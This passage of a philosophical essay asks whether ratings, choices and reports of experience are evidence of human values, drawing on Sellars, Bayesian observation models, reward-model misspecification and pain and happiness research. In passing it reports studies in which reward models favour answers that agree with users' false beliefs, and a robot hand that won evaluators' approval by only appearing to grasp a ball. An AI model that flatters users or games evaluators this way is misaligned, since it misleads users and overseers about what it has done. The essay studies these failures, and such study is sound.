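- **B.** Producing the signal takes no learned concepts.
- **C.** Knowing that someone values something does take learned concepts.

A, B and C conflict only because of the words "by itself", which mean that the signal is enough, with no other knowledge, for knowing what the person values. A and B together imply that an event requiring no concepts would be enough to give someone that knowledge, and C rules this out. Smoke, for example, has no concepts and is still evidence of fire, but only for someone who knows what a fire is and that fires produce smoke.

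If we drop A, as Sellars did with his own triad, button presses and return visits are still evidence in the way smoke is, as long as somebody can say why presses correlate with values. But condition 2 of the Principle of Inferential Justification then applies. The company needs some justification for believing that a thumbs-up makes it probable that the woman values the answer, and it can't get that justification from the thumbs-up.

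Dropping B is natural for reports and ratings. A woman who presses thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer has learned what the button is for and has some idea of what makes an answer good. So her rating can express a judgment, which is a gain, but the company has to find out what that judgment was. If she has learned to use the button to thank the chatbot for its kindness, and the company takes it as a mark for accuracy, the company will misread every press.

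Dropping C means holding that some knowledge of values takes no learning. When a hungry baby turns towards milk, wanting the milk and knowing that it wants it may be the same thing. Even then, this covers only the simplest wants. It doesn't cover whether the woman values honesty from the chatbot more than comfort, because that takes some grasp of what honesty is. An observer also still has to distinguish wanting from reflex.

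Giving up A is the smallest loss, and engineers could keep doing most of what they do now. But they could no longer treat a signal as ground truth for values without saying why.

In the necktie shop, one man made the report, knew how far to trust it and drew the conclusion. RLHF divides this work among several parties. The woman presses the button, the reward model learns to predict such presses, and the company decides that those predictions should shape the chatbot. The reward model is close to Sellars's thermometer, because nothing in its training requires it to represent why a press should be evidence of a value. The engineers chose the formula that links presses to scores, so if anyone is justified in reading the scores as values, it is the engineers, not the model. A more capable system might have the concepts to question the evidence it learns from, and might then share in the justification,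 but standard reward-model training makes no use of such an ability.

A reliabilist would correctly point out that the machine may not need any of this to succeed. If thumbs-up presses do track what people value, a chatbot trained on them may come to serve those values, even if no one can show that it will. So the absence of a given doesn't prove that value learning fails. But a company that can't show its process is reliable is in the same situation as Norman, because it has no reason to believe the process is reliable even if it is.

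The usual test of a reward model can't show whether ratings reveal values. Engineers set aside some of the ratings, train the model on the others, and check how well it predicts those they set aside. This measures how well the model has learned to predict ratings, but it checks ratings only against other ratings, like the person who checks her colour vision against itself. John could have looked at the tie a thousand times under the electric light, and it would have looked green every time. He found out its real colour by taking it outside, and he could learn from that only because he had some reason to think that daylight shows the colours of ties better than a lamp does.

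## How a signal becomes evidence about values

John could tell a tie's colour under the electric light once he knew how that light changes the look of blue cloth. A company that wants to infer values from a thumbs-up needs similar knowledge about what makes people press the button. Probability theory specifies where that knowledge enters the inference.

Let V be a hypothesis about what the woman values and s a signal she has produced. According to Bayes' rule,

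P(V | s) = P(s | V) × P(V) / P(s).

P(V) is the probability of the hypothesis before the signal arrives, and P(V | s) is its probability afterwards. P(s | V), the *likelihood*, is the probability that she would produce this signal if the hypothesis were true. An *observation model* gives the likelihood of every signal under every hypothesis, so it is a theory of how values produce signals. P(s) is the average of P(s | V) over all the hypotheses, weighted by P(V).

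When somebody compares two hypotheses, P(s) cancels:

odds after the signal = odds before it × P(s | V1) / P(s | V2).

The signal can change the odds only through the last ratio, and the server's log contains neither of the two probabilities in that ratio. Condition 2 of the Principle of Inferential Justification requires the company to justify a belief, and an observation model expresses that belief in numbers.

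### Ten top marks for flattery

Suppose a user gives a flattering answer top marks. H1 is the hypothesis that she values honest criticism, and H2 that she values reassurance. In model A, for *accurate*, ratings track people's considered values. In model C, for *courteous*, people who value criticism rate politely even when an answer disappoints them, while people who value reassurance take flattery for granted and save top marks for something warmer. These invented figures give the probability of top marks:

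| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| H1: values honest criticism | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| H2: values reassurance | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Suppose H1 and H2 are equally likely at the start. Under model A, the rating is four times as probable if H2 is true as if H1 is true, so the probability of H2 rises to 0.8. Under model C, the rating is twice as probable if H1 is true, so the probability of H1 rises to 0.67. If she gives ten flattering answers top marks, the ratios multiply. The odds are then 4^10, or about a million to one, for H2 under model A, and 2^10, or about a thousand to one, for H1 under model C. Two engineers who start with these different models will disagree more after ten ratings than after one, and both will be more confident.

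More data may not show which model is right. If the user gives flattering answers top marks about 80 per cent of the time, the data soon rule out H1 with model A, which predicts 20 per cent, and H2 with model C, which predicts 40. But H2 with model A and H1 with model C both predict 80 per cent, so further ratings of this kind will never separate them. If a learner starts with even odds on H1 and H2, its conclusion about the user then depends entirely on what it assumed about raters. With 90 per cent initial confidence in model A, it will end up about 90 per cent confident in H2. With 50 per cent, it will stay at even odds.

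The company could try to measure the figures in the table by counting the top marks given by users who value honest criticism. But it would first have to identify those users, perhaps with a survey. Survey answers need an observation model too, because people who are polite to chatbots may also be polite to interviewers.

### Formulas for marks and actions

Engineers usually write an observation model as a formula. The Bradley–Terry formula is one, because it turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a person marks one of them as better. For actions, the usual formula is *Boltzmann rationality*:

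P(c) = e^(β·r(c)) / (the sum of e^(β·r(c′)) over every available option c′).

Here r(c) is the reward of option c for the person choosing. The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably she picks options with higher rewards. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more often. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. For one step in a longer task, engineers replace r(c) with the total reward she can expect if she takes that step and acts well afterwards.

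A person with β = 3 who prefers one option by one point picks it exactly as often as a person with β = 1 who prefers it by three points. These choices depend only on β times the reward, so an observer can't tell from them whether a person is careful with a mild preference or careless with a strong one.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify the formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Suppose all we know about a person is that her choices come within a certain margin of the best on average. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann pattern has the highest entropy, which means it makes the fewest further assumptions. That makes it a sensible default when we know nothing else about how people go wrong. But it implies that people choose equally good answers equally often, whereas a rater who leans towards flattery chooses the more flattering of two equally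 good answers more often.

### Reading every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan propose treating every kind of feedback as a choice, even when nobody has offered the person any options. An engineer has to specify what else the person could have done, and what each option would mean for the robot's behaviour. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so switching it off is evidence that she would rather have the robot stand still than do what it was about to do. If she says "Do not go into the water", a robot that never moves would be obeying her, but she would have said something else if she had wanted it to stay still. Even a row of shoes at the front door is evidence of what someone wants, because the shoes could have been left in a heap.

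Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore treat a reward as the person choosing what the robot did over what they expected it to do. Under this proposal, a thumbs-up shows that an answer was at least as good as the woman expected, and she may have expected very little. This also makes the second row of model C less odd, since a user who expects reassurance may not be impressed when she gets it.

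Because nobody observes the implicit options, engineers can get them wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she cannot judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that assumes she compared the two will learn that she values flashy packaging. The paper finds that, in the most extreme case, the robot treats the person's feedback as the worst she could have given and updates strongly towards the opposite of what she wants. Closing the chatbot's window raises a similar problem, since the woman may have been satisfied or annoyed. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that such indirect feedback contains no definite negatives and comes from a biased selection of cases.

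Researchers have since extended the idea to more signals. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses Jeon and colleagues' formula for all its feedback. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each kind of signal its own likelihood. In its model, a rater has a hidden impression of quality and gives four stars if it falls between two thresholds, which needn't be evenly spaced. A supervisor becomes more likely to stop a robot as its mistakes add up, at a rate that depends on how unforgiving the supervisor is. *MAVRL* then multiplies the likelihoods, which assumes that signals are independent once we know the reward. If the woman presses thumbs-up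 out of habit, ten presses are hardly more informative than one, and multiplying their likelihoods would produce false confidence.

In Baur and colleagues' experiments, learning from several kinds of signal together worked better than learning from one. But Baur and colleagues, like Metz and colleagues, simulated the feedback from a known reward. Their results show how well a method recovers the values of simulated raters, but not how closely real raters resemble them.

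### What a wrong model costs

No observation model is exactly right, so it matters how easily small errors in the model cause large errors about values. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated a short-sighted person on a grid with two rewards. She went to the smaller one because she couldn't see far enough to notice the larger. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality inferred that the two rewards were nearly equal. Across the simulations, using the wrong model of the person's irrationality harmed the inference much more than the irrationality itself did.

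Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result concerns tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. They do this by making her differ from the model at precisely the actions the learner happens to see. People are unlikely to be so unlucky, and the encouraging result excludes such cases:

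expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model.

*Divergence* here measures how much the person's probabilities of choosing each action differ from the model's predictions. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires behaviour to respond smoothly to reward. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better shouldn't make her switch to vanilla. Some simple navigation problems violate the condition, but in tests with human players of a lunar-landing game, small model errors did lead to small reward errors.

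When the condition holds, improving the model improves the inferred values. This doesn't help the company in the flattery case. If the user values criticism but rates politely, model A gives her a 20 per cent chance of doing something she does 80 per cent of the time. The divergence is large, so the bound guarantees little. The company also can't detect the problem from her ratings, because model A fits them perfectly on the assumption that she values reassurance.

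Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard. They suppose that the learner knows exactly how a person behaves, and ask which errors in its model of her still let it rank every possible course of action as she would. They prove that the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong value of β, which scales all the rewards together and so leaves the ranking unchanged. A model with a single β can get the woman's ranking wrong if she chooses more carefully at noon than at midnight. A model that misjudges how heavily she discounts the future can also get it wrong. The assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no error at all. These results are compatible with the encouraging result, which allows approximate answers and excludes badly behaved people.

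More recent work looks at what raters believe and what they are still learning. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if the hand was holding the ball. Lang and Forré propose treating such approval as a response to what the evaluator *believed* had happened, which would make it good evidence that people want the ball grasped. The learner then needs a model of the evaluator's beliefs, and even an accurate model can leave the evaluator's values ambiguous. If the woman always believes that warm answers are also accurate, the learner can't tell from her marks whether she values the warmth or the accuracy.

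*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If an observer assumes only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which option is best for her, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values each option. If the observer also assumes that she makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that converge on her true rewards, counting how often she picks each option is enough to recover those amounts, up to a fixed total. The same viewing history may therefore show only which kind of film is best for her, or also how much she values each kind, depending on what the observer assumes about her.

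A Bradley–Terry model can mislead even when it is *well specified*, meaning that some set of scores reproduces the true frequencies of people's marks. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that a well-specified reward model will, on average, score agreement with a user's false belief above correction exactly when the raters lean that way. They measure this lean by averaging the log-odds of the marks, so a few corrections that raters overwhelmingly prefer can outweigh many that narrowly lose.

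To see how common the problem is, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the chatbot's reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more responses made the selected one more likely to endorse the user's mistake on questions where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less likely on the rest.

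### Sharing a telescope

The best defence of human signals is that, although they need an observation model, so does all scientific evidence. Two astronomers who disagree about whether the planets circle the sun or the earth can use the same telescope because they agree about optics. In Bayesian terms, a signal is neutral between rival hypotheses when everyone comparing them agrees on the signal's likelihood under each. Those likelihoods must differ for the signal to be evidence for one hypothesis over the other.

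Some questions about values meet this condition. Suppose the company wants to know whether a user prefers recipes in grams or in ounces. Some people rate more generously than others, but generosity has no obvious connection to liking grams. If the user compares two recipes, her generosity drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding two points to both has no effect.

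A preference for longer answers is harder to interpret. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a rater may prefer a longer answer because it *appears* more helpful, and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Two engineers will assign different likelihoods to the same rating if one thinks users want thorough answers and the other thinks length merely impresses them.

With flattery, the condition fails for a deeper reason. H1 and H2 disagree about how much the user cares about honesty compared with kindness, and how much she cares about each can affect how she rates. The way a person answers may depend on the values in dispute, whereas a telescope's lenses work the same way whichever theory of the planets is true. Someone who cares a great deal about privacy, for example, may refuse to take part in a survey about it. In such cases, people who hold rival hypotheses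 need to agree on how the value affects the signal. They may not manage to, because an engineer who thinks users want reassurance has little reason to suspect that a thumbs-up is mere politeness, while one who thinks they want criticism has good reason to.

Neutrality can also disappear when someone proposes a new hypothesis. Two engineers who both accept model A can use a handful of ratings to settle whether a user values criticism or reassurance, but those ratings no longer settle the question once a colleague suggests model C.

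Astronomers can also check a telescope by pointing it at a distant tower and then walking over to the tower. Factual questions allow a similar check on raters. Shapira and colleagues could call the preference for agreement a bias because they knew the right answers, and they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. But nobody has a right answer to compare with the woman's ratings of responses about her quarrel with her sister. The company might reasonably assume that people who like agreement about facts also like it about family quarrels, and correct her ratings to allow for that, but this would add another assumption to its observation model.

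### Does a neural network need an observation model?

In standard RLHF, training a large neural network on lots of raw data doesn't avoid these assumptions, because the observation model is part of the training target. Training makes people's marks as probable as possible according to the Bradley–Terry formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* identifies this procedure as maximum-likelihood estimation of a logit model, which economists have long used to analyse choices. The network can learn almost any set of scores, but the formula fixes how scores turn into marks, and more data won't change it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends the formula as a useful approximation that often works well.

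People sometimes make choices that no set of scores can reproduce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different feature decides each comparison. The network will still score all three answers, which puts them in some order.

Other training methods make similar assumptions. When Metz and colleagues train a network to match numerical ratings as closely as possible, they treat each rating as the reward plus some error. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the chatbot on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still assumes that the comparisons follow Bradley–Terry, and it expresses the reward through the chatbot's own probabilities (*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, 2025).

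A network that only predicts which button people will press needs no theory of values, but even perfect predictions can't distinguish H2 with model A from H1 with model C. The same problem applies to behaviour in general, because the likelihood of a person's behaviour given her reward is undefined without assumptions about how she plans, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

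A language model trained on novels, reviews and advice columns may do better than a formula, because those texts contain a great deal about tact. It could suggest model C where an engineer would have assumed model A. Lang and Forré propose using such general-purpose models to represent what evaluators believe, since nobody can list all the concepts a real evaluator uses. A learned observation model might well be more accurate than a one-line formula, but it would be spread across billions of parameters, so the company would find it much harder to check what the model assumes about the woman's thumbs-up.

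## Reports of experience

Inferring values from a button press requires a theory of why people press buttons. Pain seems to be an exception. When someone puts her hand on a hot stove, it feels bad, and that seems to be enough for her to know that the experience is bad. She doesn't infer it from what she knows about stoves, nerves or her own preferences. If any signal is evidence of value before anyone interprets it, a report of such a feeling should be.

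### Acquaintance with pleasure and pain

Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, builds an entire ethical theory on feelings like this one. He starts with an argument for giving up every moral belief, which has four premises:

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is in error.
2. There is widespread moral disagreement.
3. Where there is widespread error about a topic, people should keep only those beliefs about it that come from reliable processes.
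4. If there is widespread error about morality, no process for forming moral beliefs is reliable.

Premises 1 and 2 imply widespread moral error, and the other two then undermine every moral belief. Sinhababu illustrates the depth of the disagreement with the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors. In the poem, this is a minor event in a happy ending.

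Sinhababu then makes one exception to premise 4. In *phenomenal introspection*, a person considers her own experience and determines what it is like. Someone looking at a lemon can notice that her experience of yellow is bright. In the same way, he argues, someone enjoying a massage can notice that her pleasure is good. He considers doubting this process about as radical as doubting eyesight. He concludes that people should keep the belief that pleasure is good and displeasure bad, along with whatever follows from it, and drop their other moral beliefs. He later restates the argument in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, saying that introspection reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good and that no other process is independently reliable in producing moral beliefs.

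Sharon Rawlette, writing as Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, makes a more direct claim. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. All pleasant experiences share a felt quality that only the word "goodness" describes accurately, and all unpleasant ones share a felt quality of badness.
2. People get their concepts of intrinsic goodness and badness from feeling these qualities.
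3. So an experience with one of these qualities is good or bad in itself, whatever anyone judges about it.

Patients on morphine seem to be a problem for Hewitt, because they often say they still feel the pain but no longer mind it. Some philosophers conclude that pain is bad only because people react against it. Hewitt replies that ordinary pain has two parts, a bodily sensation and a felt badness, and that morphine removes the second. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds instead that the painfulness of pain consists in our inclination to fight the sensation. Hewitt objects to views of this kind by imagining a woman who smiles and asks for more when somebody pricks her with a pin, but inwardly is desperate for it to stop. If we can imagine such a woman, there is more to the badness of pain than a tendency to avoid it.

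The Sellarsian dilemma applies to both arguments. If a person's awareness of her pain represents the pain as bad, it could be mistaken. Sinhababu can accept this, because he claims only that introspection is reliable. But he supports its reliability by comparing it to eyesight and by arguing that creatures who couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have died without reproducing. Nobody learns either of these things by attending to a pleasure. His foundation may still justify the belief that pleasure is good, as a reliabilist would say, but anyone who cites it in an argument needs other knowledge to support it.

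Hewitt's view fits better with the alternative, that awareness of pain involves no claim and so can't be wrong. She could use Fumerton's theory of acquaintance to explain how such awareness justifies the thought that the pain is bad. That is plausible for a thought as modest as "this is bad", about a pain someone feels now. But Korsgaard, who presumably has the same kinds of pain as Hewitt, finds no badness in them apart from her own resistance. Attending to a pain doesn't settle which of them has described it correctly.

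The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that if the value of pleasure is something beyond the pleasure itself, direct acquaintance with the pleasure doesn't give anyone access to its value. Hewitt avoids this objection by saying that the felt quality and the value are the same thing. She then has to answer G. E. Moore, who pointed out that someone can agree that an experience is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. In her view, the question seems open partly because "good" also covers an experience's consequences, which nobody can know just by feeling it. That may be right, but it is an argument about the meaning of "good", and people need that argument before they can treat their pleasure as evidence about value.

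### The feeling, the judgment and the number

Suppose a doctor asks a patient how bad his pain is, and he says "seven". His answer involves a feeling, a judgment ("this hurts a lot"), and a number. The judgment requires concepts and can be false. The number depends on what he imagines a ten would be like and on why he thinks the doctor is asking. The arguments about acquaintance concern the feeling and, at most, the simplest judgments about it, whereas other people, and any AI system that learns from him, receive the number.

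Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people grossly misjudge their current experience even when they reflect on it calmly. When his wife tells him that he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again, he sincerely looks for anger in himself and finds none. He thinks he is usually wrong on these occasions, and that his wife can judge his mood better from his face than he can by introspection.

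His second case is eyesight. Most people think they see a good part of their desk clearly at any one moment. To test this, a person can keep her eyes on a point ahead, hold a playing card at arm's length just out of view, and move it slowly towards the centre. She will probably be surprised at how close it has to come before she can tell a jack from a queen, because at that distance the eye sees sharply only in an area about the size of a thumbnail. Schwitzgebel grants that the test measures only what people can *see*, which might differ from what their visual experience is like. But when he asks people to attend to parts of the scene they aren't looking at, most decide that their experience was never clear there. Either their first answer or their second is wrong, and both came from introspection.

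Experts disagree too. At a seminar in 2002, professional philosophers of mind spent a week on questions that included whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond the mental images and emotions that come with it. At the end, 17 said it does and eight said it doesn't, though all of them had their own thinking to examine.

Schwitzgebel's reasoning resembles Sinhababu's own argument against morality, in which disagreement implies error and enough error implies an unreliable process. Sinhababu needs that reasoning to work against moral beliefs but not against introspection. He replies that most of Schwitzgebel's examples involve people who reason about what they are probably experiencing instead of introspecting. This may defend introspection, but it doesn't help anyone who has to rely on a report, because "I'm not angry" reads the same whether the speaker introspected or just assumed that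 a reasonable person wouldn't be angry about dishes.

Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, offer a different defence. They distinguish being aware *that* one's experience is a certain way from being aware *of* the experience itself, and they argue that evidence against the first may not count against the second. A person could then be aware of her anger itself and still misjudge it. *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, a commentary on Schwitzgebel's later book, also separates how often people misjudge their experience from what those errors mean for theories of knowledge. Neither reply makes reports more trustworthy, because a report expresses a judgment that one's experience is a certain way.

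Schwitzgebel concedes that it is hard to see how anyone could go badly wrong about vivid pain, and objects only to treating it as typical. Mild pains shade into itches and tingles, and a football player may sincerely deny that he is hurt. Schwitzgebel suspects that people have an even poorer sense of what makes them happy, and he asks his readers whether they really enjoy Christmas. The woman's report that she enjoys her evenings with the chatbot is more like a report about enjoying Christmas than a report of pain from touching a stove.

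### Moments and memories

Most reports are about past experiences. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes *experienced utility*, how good or bad each moment is as it happens, from *remembered utility*, how good or bad the whole episode seems afterwards. In 1996, he and the physician Donald Redelmeier published a comparison of the two in 154 patients undergoing a colonoscopy and 133 undergoing lithotripsy, which breaks up hard deposits such as kidney stones.

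As Shadmehr (2013) summarises the study, colonoscopy patients rated their pain on a scale once a minute, and an hour after the procedure they rated the total pain on the same scale. Pain at the worst moment was the best single predictor of the later rating, with a correlation of about 0.6 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation was about 0.4 for pain at the end and about 0.67 for the two combined. The length of the procedure did not predict the later rating, although it ranged from four to 67 minutes. Memories were also fairly stable. When some of the patients rated the total pain again six months later, their answers correlated with the first ones at 0.77.

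Shadmehr also describes an earlier experiment from *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman and colleagues, 1993). Thirty-two volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters warmed the water by about a degree. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the longer one, even though it contained all the discomfort of the shorter trial and half a minute more.

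Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this idea in a randomized trial of 682 patients. For half the patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which is uncomfortable but hurts less than moving it. The patients didn't know which group they were in.

| | Usual ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
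| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain throughout (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration (minutes) | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending clearly improved patients' memories of the procedure, but its effect on whether they came back is less certain. The difference of five percentage points could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, their reasons for the procedure and what the doctors had found.

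Average pain predicted memory best in the trial (0.56), ahead of peak pain (0.44), which also complicates the popular summary that people remember only the peak and the end. Pain in the first three minutes predicted memory about as well as pain in the last three (0.32 and 0.33), and duration again hardly mattered (0.10). The trial also didn't show patients remembering more total pain as less, because average pain multiplied by duration was almost the same in the two groups, at roughly 99 and 97 pain-minutes. The cold-water experiment is better evidence that people can prefer an episode with more pain in it.

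People can report an experience in the moment or from memory, and it is an open question which report should count. Sinhababu supports introspection by quoting Kahneman's claim that "experienced utility is best measured by moment-based methods". But showing how best to measure experienced utility doesn't show that it, rather than remembered utility, is what matters.

Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000), who had argued about this in print, agree in *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* that instructions to rate "total pain" are hard to write and hard to follow, and that a patient who is asked "How painful was your colonoscopy?" can properly answer by describing the worst moment. A patient who does so has answered a different question from the one the researchers had in mind, rather than forgotten how long the procedure took.

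Kahneman thinks that the neglect of duration goes beyond such misunderstandings. About a month after their colonoscopy, 89 of the patients in the 1996 study said whether they would choose another one or a stomach X-ray in future, and their preference had almost no correlation (0.01) with how long the colonoscopy had taken. Ariely and Loewenstein answer that most of the patients had received drugs, some of which distort the sense of time. They add that ignoring duration may have been sensible because, judging by what four experts told them, the length of one colonoscopy doesn't predict the length of the patient's next one. Kahneman points out that the drugs can't have dulled everything, because the patients' pain averaged 7.7 out of 10 at its worst and they were asked about it every minute.

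Better data could settle some of this, such as how much the drugs affected patients' sense of time. Data can also show which record predicts behaviour better. In the 2003 trial, pain during the procedure didn't significantly predict who came back, but memory of it did. Of the patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the mildest of eight unpleasant experiences, 64 per cent returned, against 45 per cent of those who ranked it as the worst. A clinic that wants to forecast attendance would therefore do better to use patients' memories, but this doesn't show that memory is the more accurate measure of how much they suffered, since people would act on their memories even if those memories were wrong.

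Moment-by-moment ratings have to be added up to judge a whole episode. The usual sum treats ten minutes of pain at level 8 as exactly as bad as 20 minutes at level 4, but patients never said the two were equal. Relying on memory instead means accepting that a person can judge an episode correctly while almost ignoring its duration. Researchers could show a patient his own minute-by-minute record and ask again which procedure he would rather repeat. If he changed his mind, that would be a reason to distrust his first answer. But his second answer would also be a judgment about the past, and seeing the graph could influence it.

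The company has the same problem with its chatbot. It might have 60 reports of a pleasant evening and one report, two months later, that the evenings did the woman no good. Adding up the evening reports favours the chatbot, but her overall judgment goes against it. Her regret may mostly reflect how the last few conversations went, but it may also reflect things that didn't show up in any single evening, such as the friends she didn't call.

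### What the numbers on a scale mean

Even if everyone judged their feelings perfectly, researchers would still have to turn those judgments into numbers. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show how much can depend on how they do this. Surveys typically ask people whether they are, say, not too happy, pretty happy or very happy. Researchers code the answers 1, 2 and 3 and compare averages. But the answers give only an order, so they don't imply that the step from "pretty" to "very" is the same size as the step from "not too" to "pretty".

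Take two invented groups:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Mean, scored 1, 2, 3 | Mean, scored 1, 2, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Group B | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.1 | 2.4 |

With the usual scores, group B is happier. If being very happy is a much bigger step up, as in the last column, group A is happier by a wide margin. Both sets of scores keep the answers in the same order, so we can't tell from the answers which set to use. The ranking can change because group A has more people at both ends of the scale, so stretching the top favors group A and stretching the bottom favors group B.

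Bond and Lang prove that the conditions for ranking two groups' average happiness without such assumptions are so strong that real data will probably never meet them. A common fix is to assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. This ranks the groups reliably only if the two curves are equally wide; otherwise, a rescoring can reverse the ranking. The companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, re-examines nine well-known findings and shows that none of them follows from the order of the answers alone. These include the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness and the claim that happiness is U-shaped over a lifetime.

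Some economists have replied by comparing medians instead of means, since rescoring never changes which of two groups has the happier middle person. But a median doesn't reflect how miserable the most miserable people are. Other economists measure how long people take to answer, on the theory that someone close to the border between two answers hesitates longer. If they are right, response times give some information about differences among people who tick the same box.

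The most thorough reply is Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025, revised June 2026), which examines how unevenly people actually use these scales. It measures unevenness as how much the gaps between neighbouring answers vary, divided by the most they could vary. Equal gaps score 0, and a scale on which a single step covers the whole range scores 1. Scoring the three answers 1, 2 and 6 gives an unevenness of 0.6, which is high. But group A overtakes group B once the top answer is worth more than 3.25, which requires an unevenness of only about 0.11.

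In new experiments using several methods, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that many people space the answers evenly or nearly evenly, and few space them extremely unevenly. They then reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, with more than 28,000 estimates. About 25 per cent of the results change sign under some plausible rescoring, so that an apparent benefit becomes a harm or the reverse. The figure rises to about 60 per cent if any rescoring that keeps the answers in order is allowed. The most statistically significant results hold up best. Of the estimates that were significant at the 0.1 per cent level, roughly 95 per cent stay significant at the 5 per cent level under every rescoring.

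These findings answer the most sweeping version of Bond and Lang's objection. Most published results hold up, because most rescorings that could overturn them would require people to use the scale in ways they don't. But this reply relies on an observation model supported by evidence. That evidence also has to come from comparing people's answers with something else they say or do, since nobody can directly observe the satisfaction that an answer reports.

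The sizes of effects are much less secure than their directions. Kaiser and Lepinteur find that the harm of unemployment and the benefit of income are each fairly robust, but the amount of income that would make up for losing a job varies substantially even under plausible rescorings. An AI system that has to weigh one good against another needs this kind of figure.

Kaiser and Lepinteur also set aside whether one person's six means the same as another's. On a pain scale where ten means "extreme pain", a patient who has given birth without pain relief and one who has never broken a bone may imagine very different levels of pain at ten.

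### The experience machine

Even if all these problems were solved and a system knew exactly how every moment felt to everyone, it might still not know what they value. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in its tank would feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend, and wouldn't know she was in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and be certain kinds of people, not just have the experience of it.

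People might refuse for other reasons, such as a fear that the machine will break down or a reluctance to give up the life they have. Psychologists call a preference for things as they are *status quo bias*. To test for it, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?*, asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When students were told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87 per cent chose to stay, compared with about half when they were told that they were really rich artists in Monaco.

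Most of the students should have left in both versions if contact with reality mattered to people above everything else, and they should have chosen whichever life felt better, real or familiar or not, if only the quality of experience mattered. The even split over Monaco suggests that many people are attached to the life they know, which probably also explains some of the refusals of Nozick's original offer. It is harder to say whether refusing for that reason is a mistake. A person who doesn't want to leave her family for a richer stranger's life may be showing a bias or showing what she values, and the percentages would be the same in either case.

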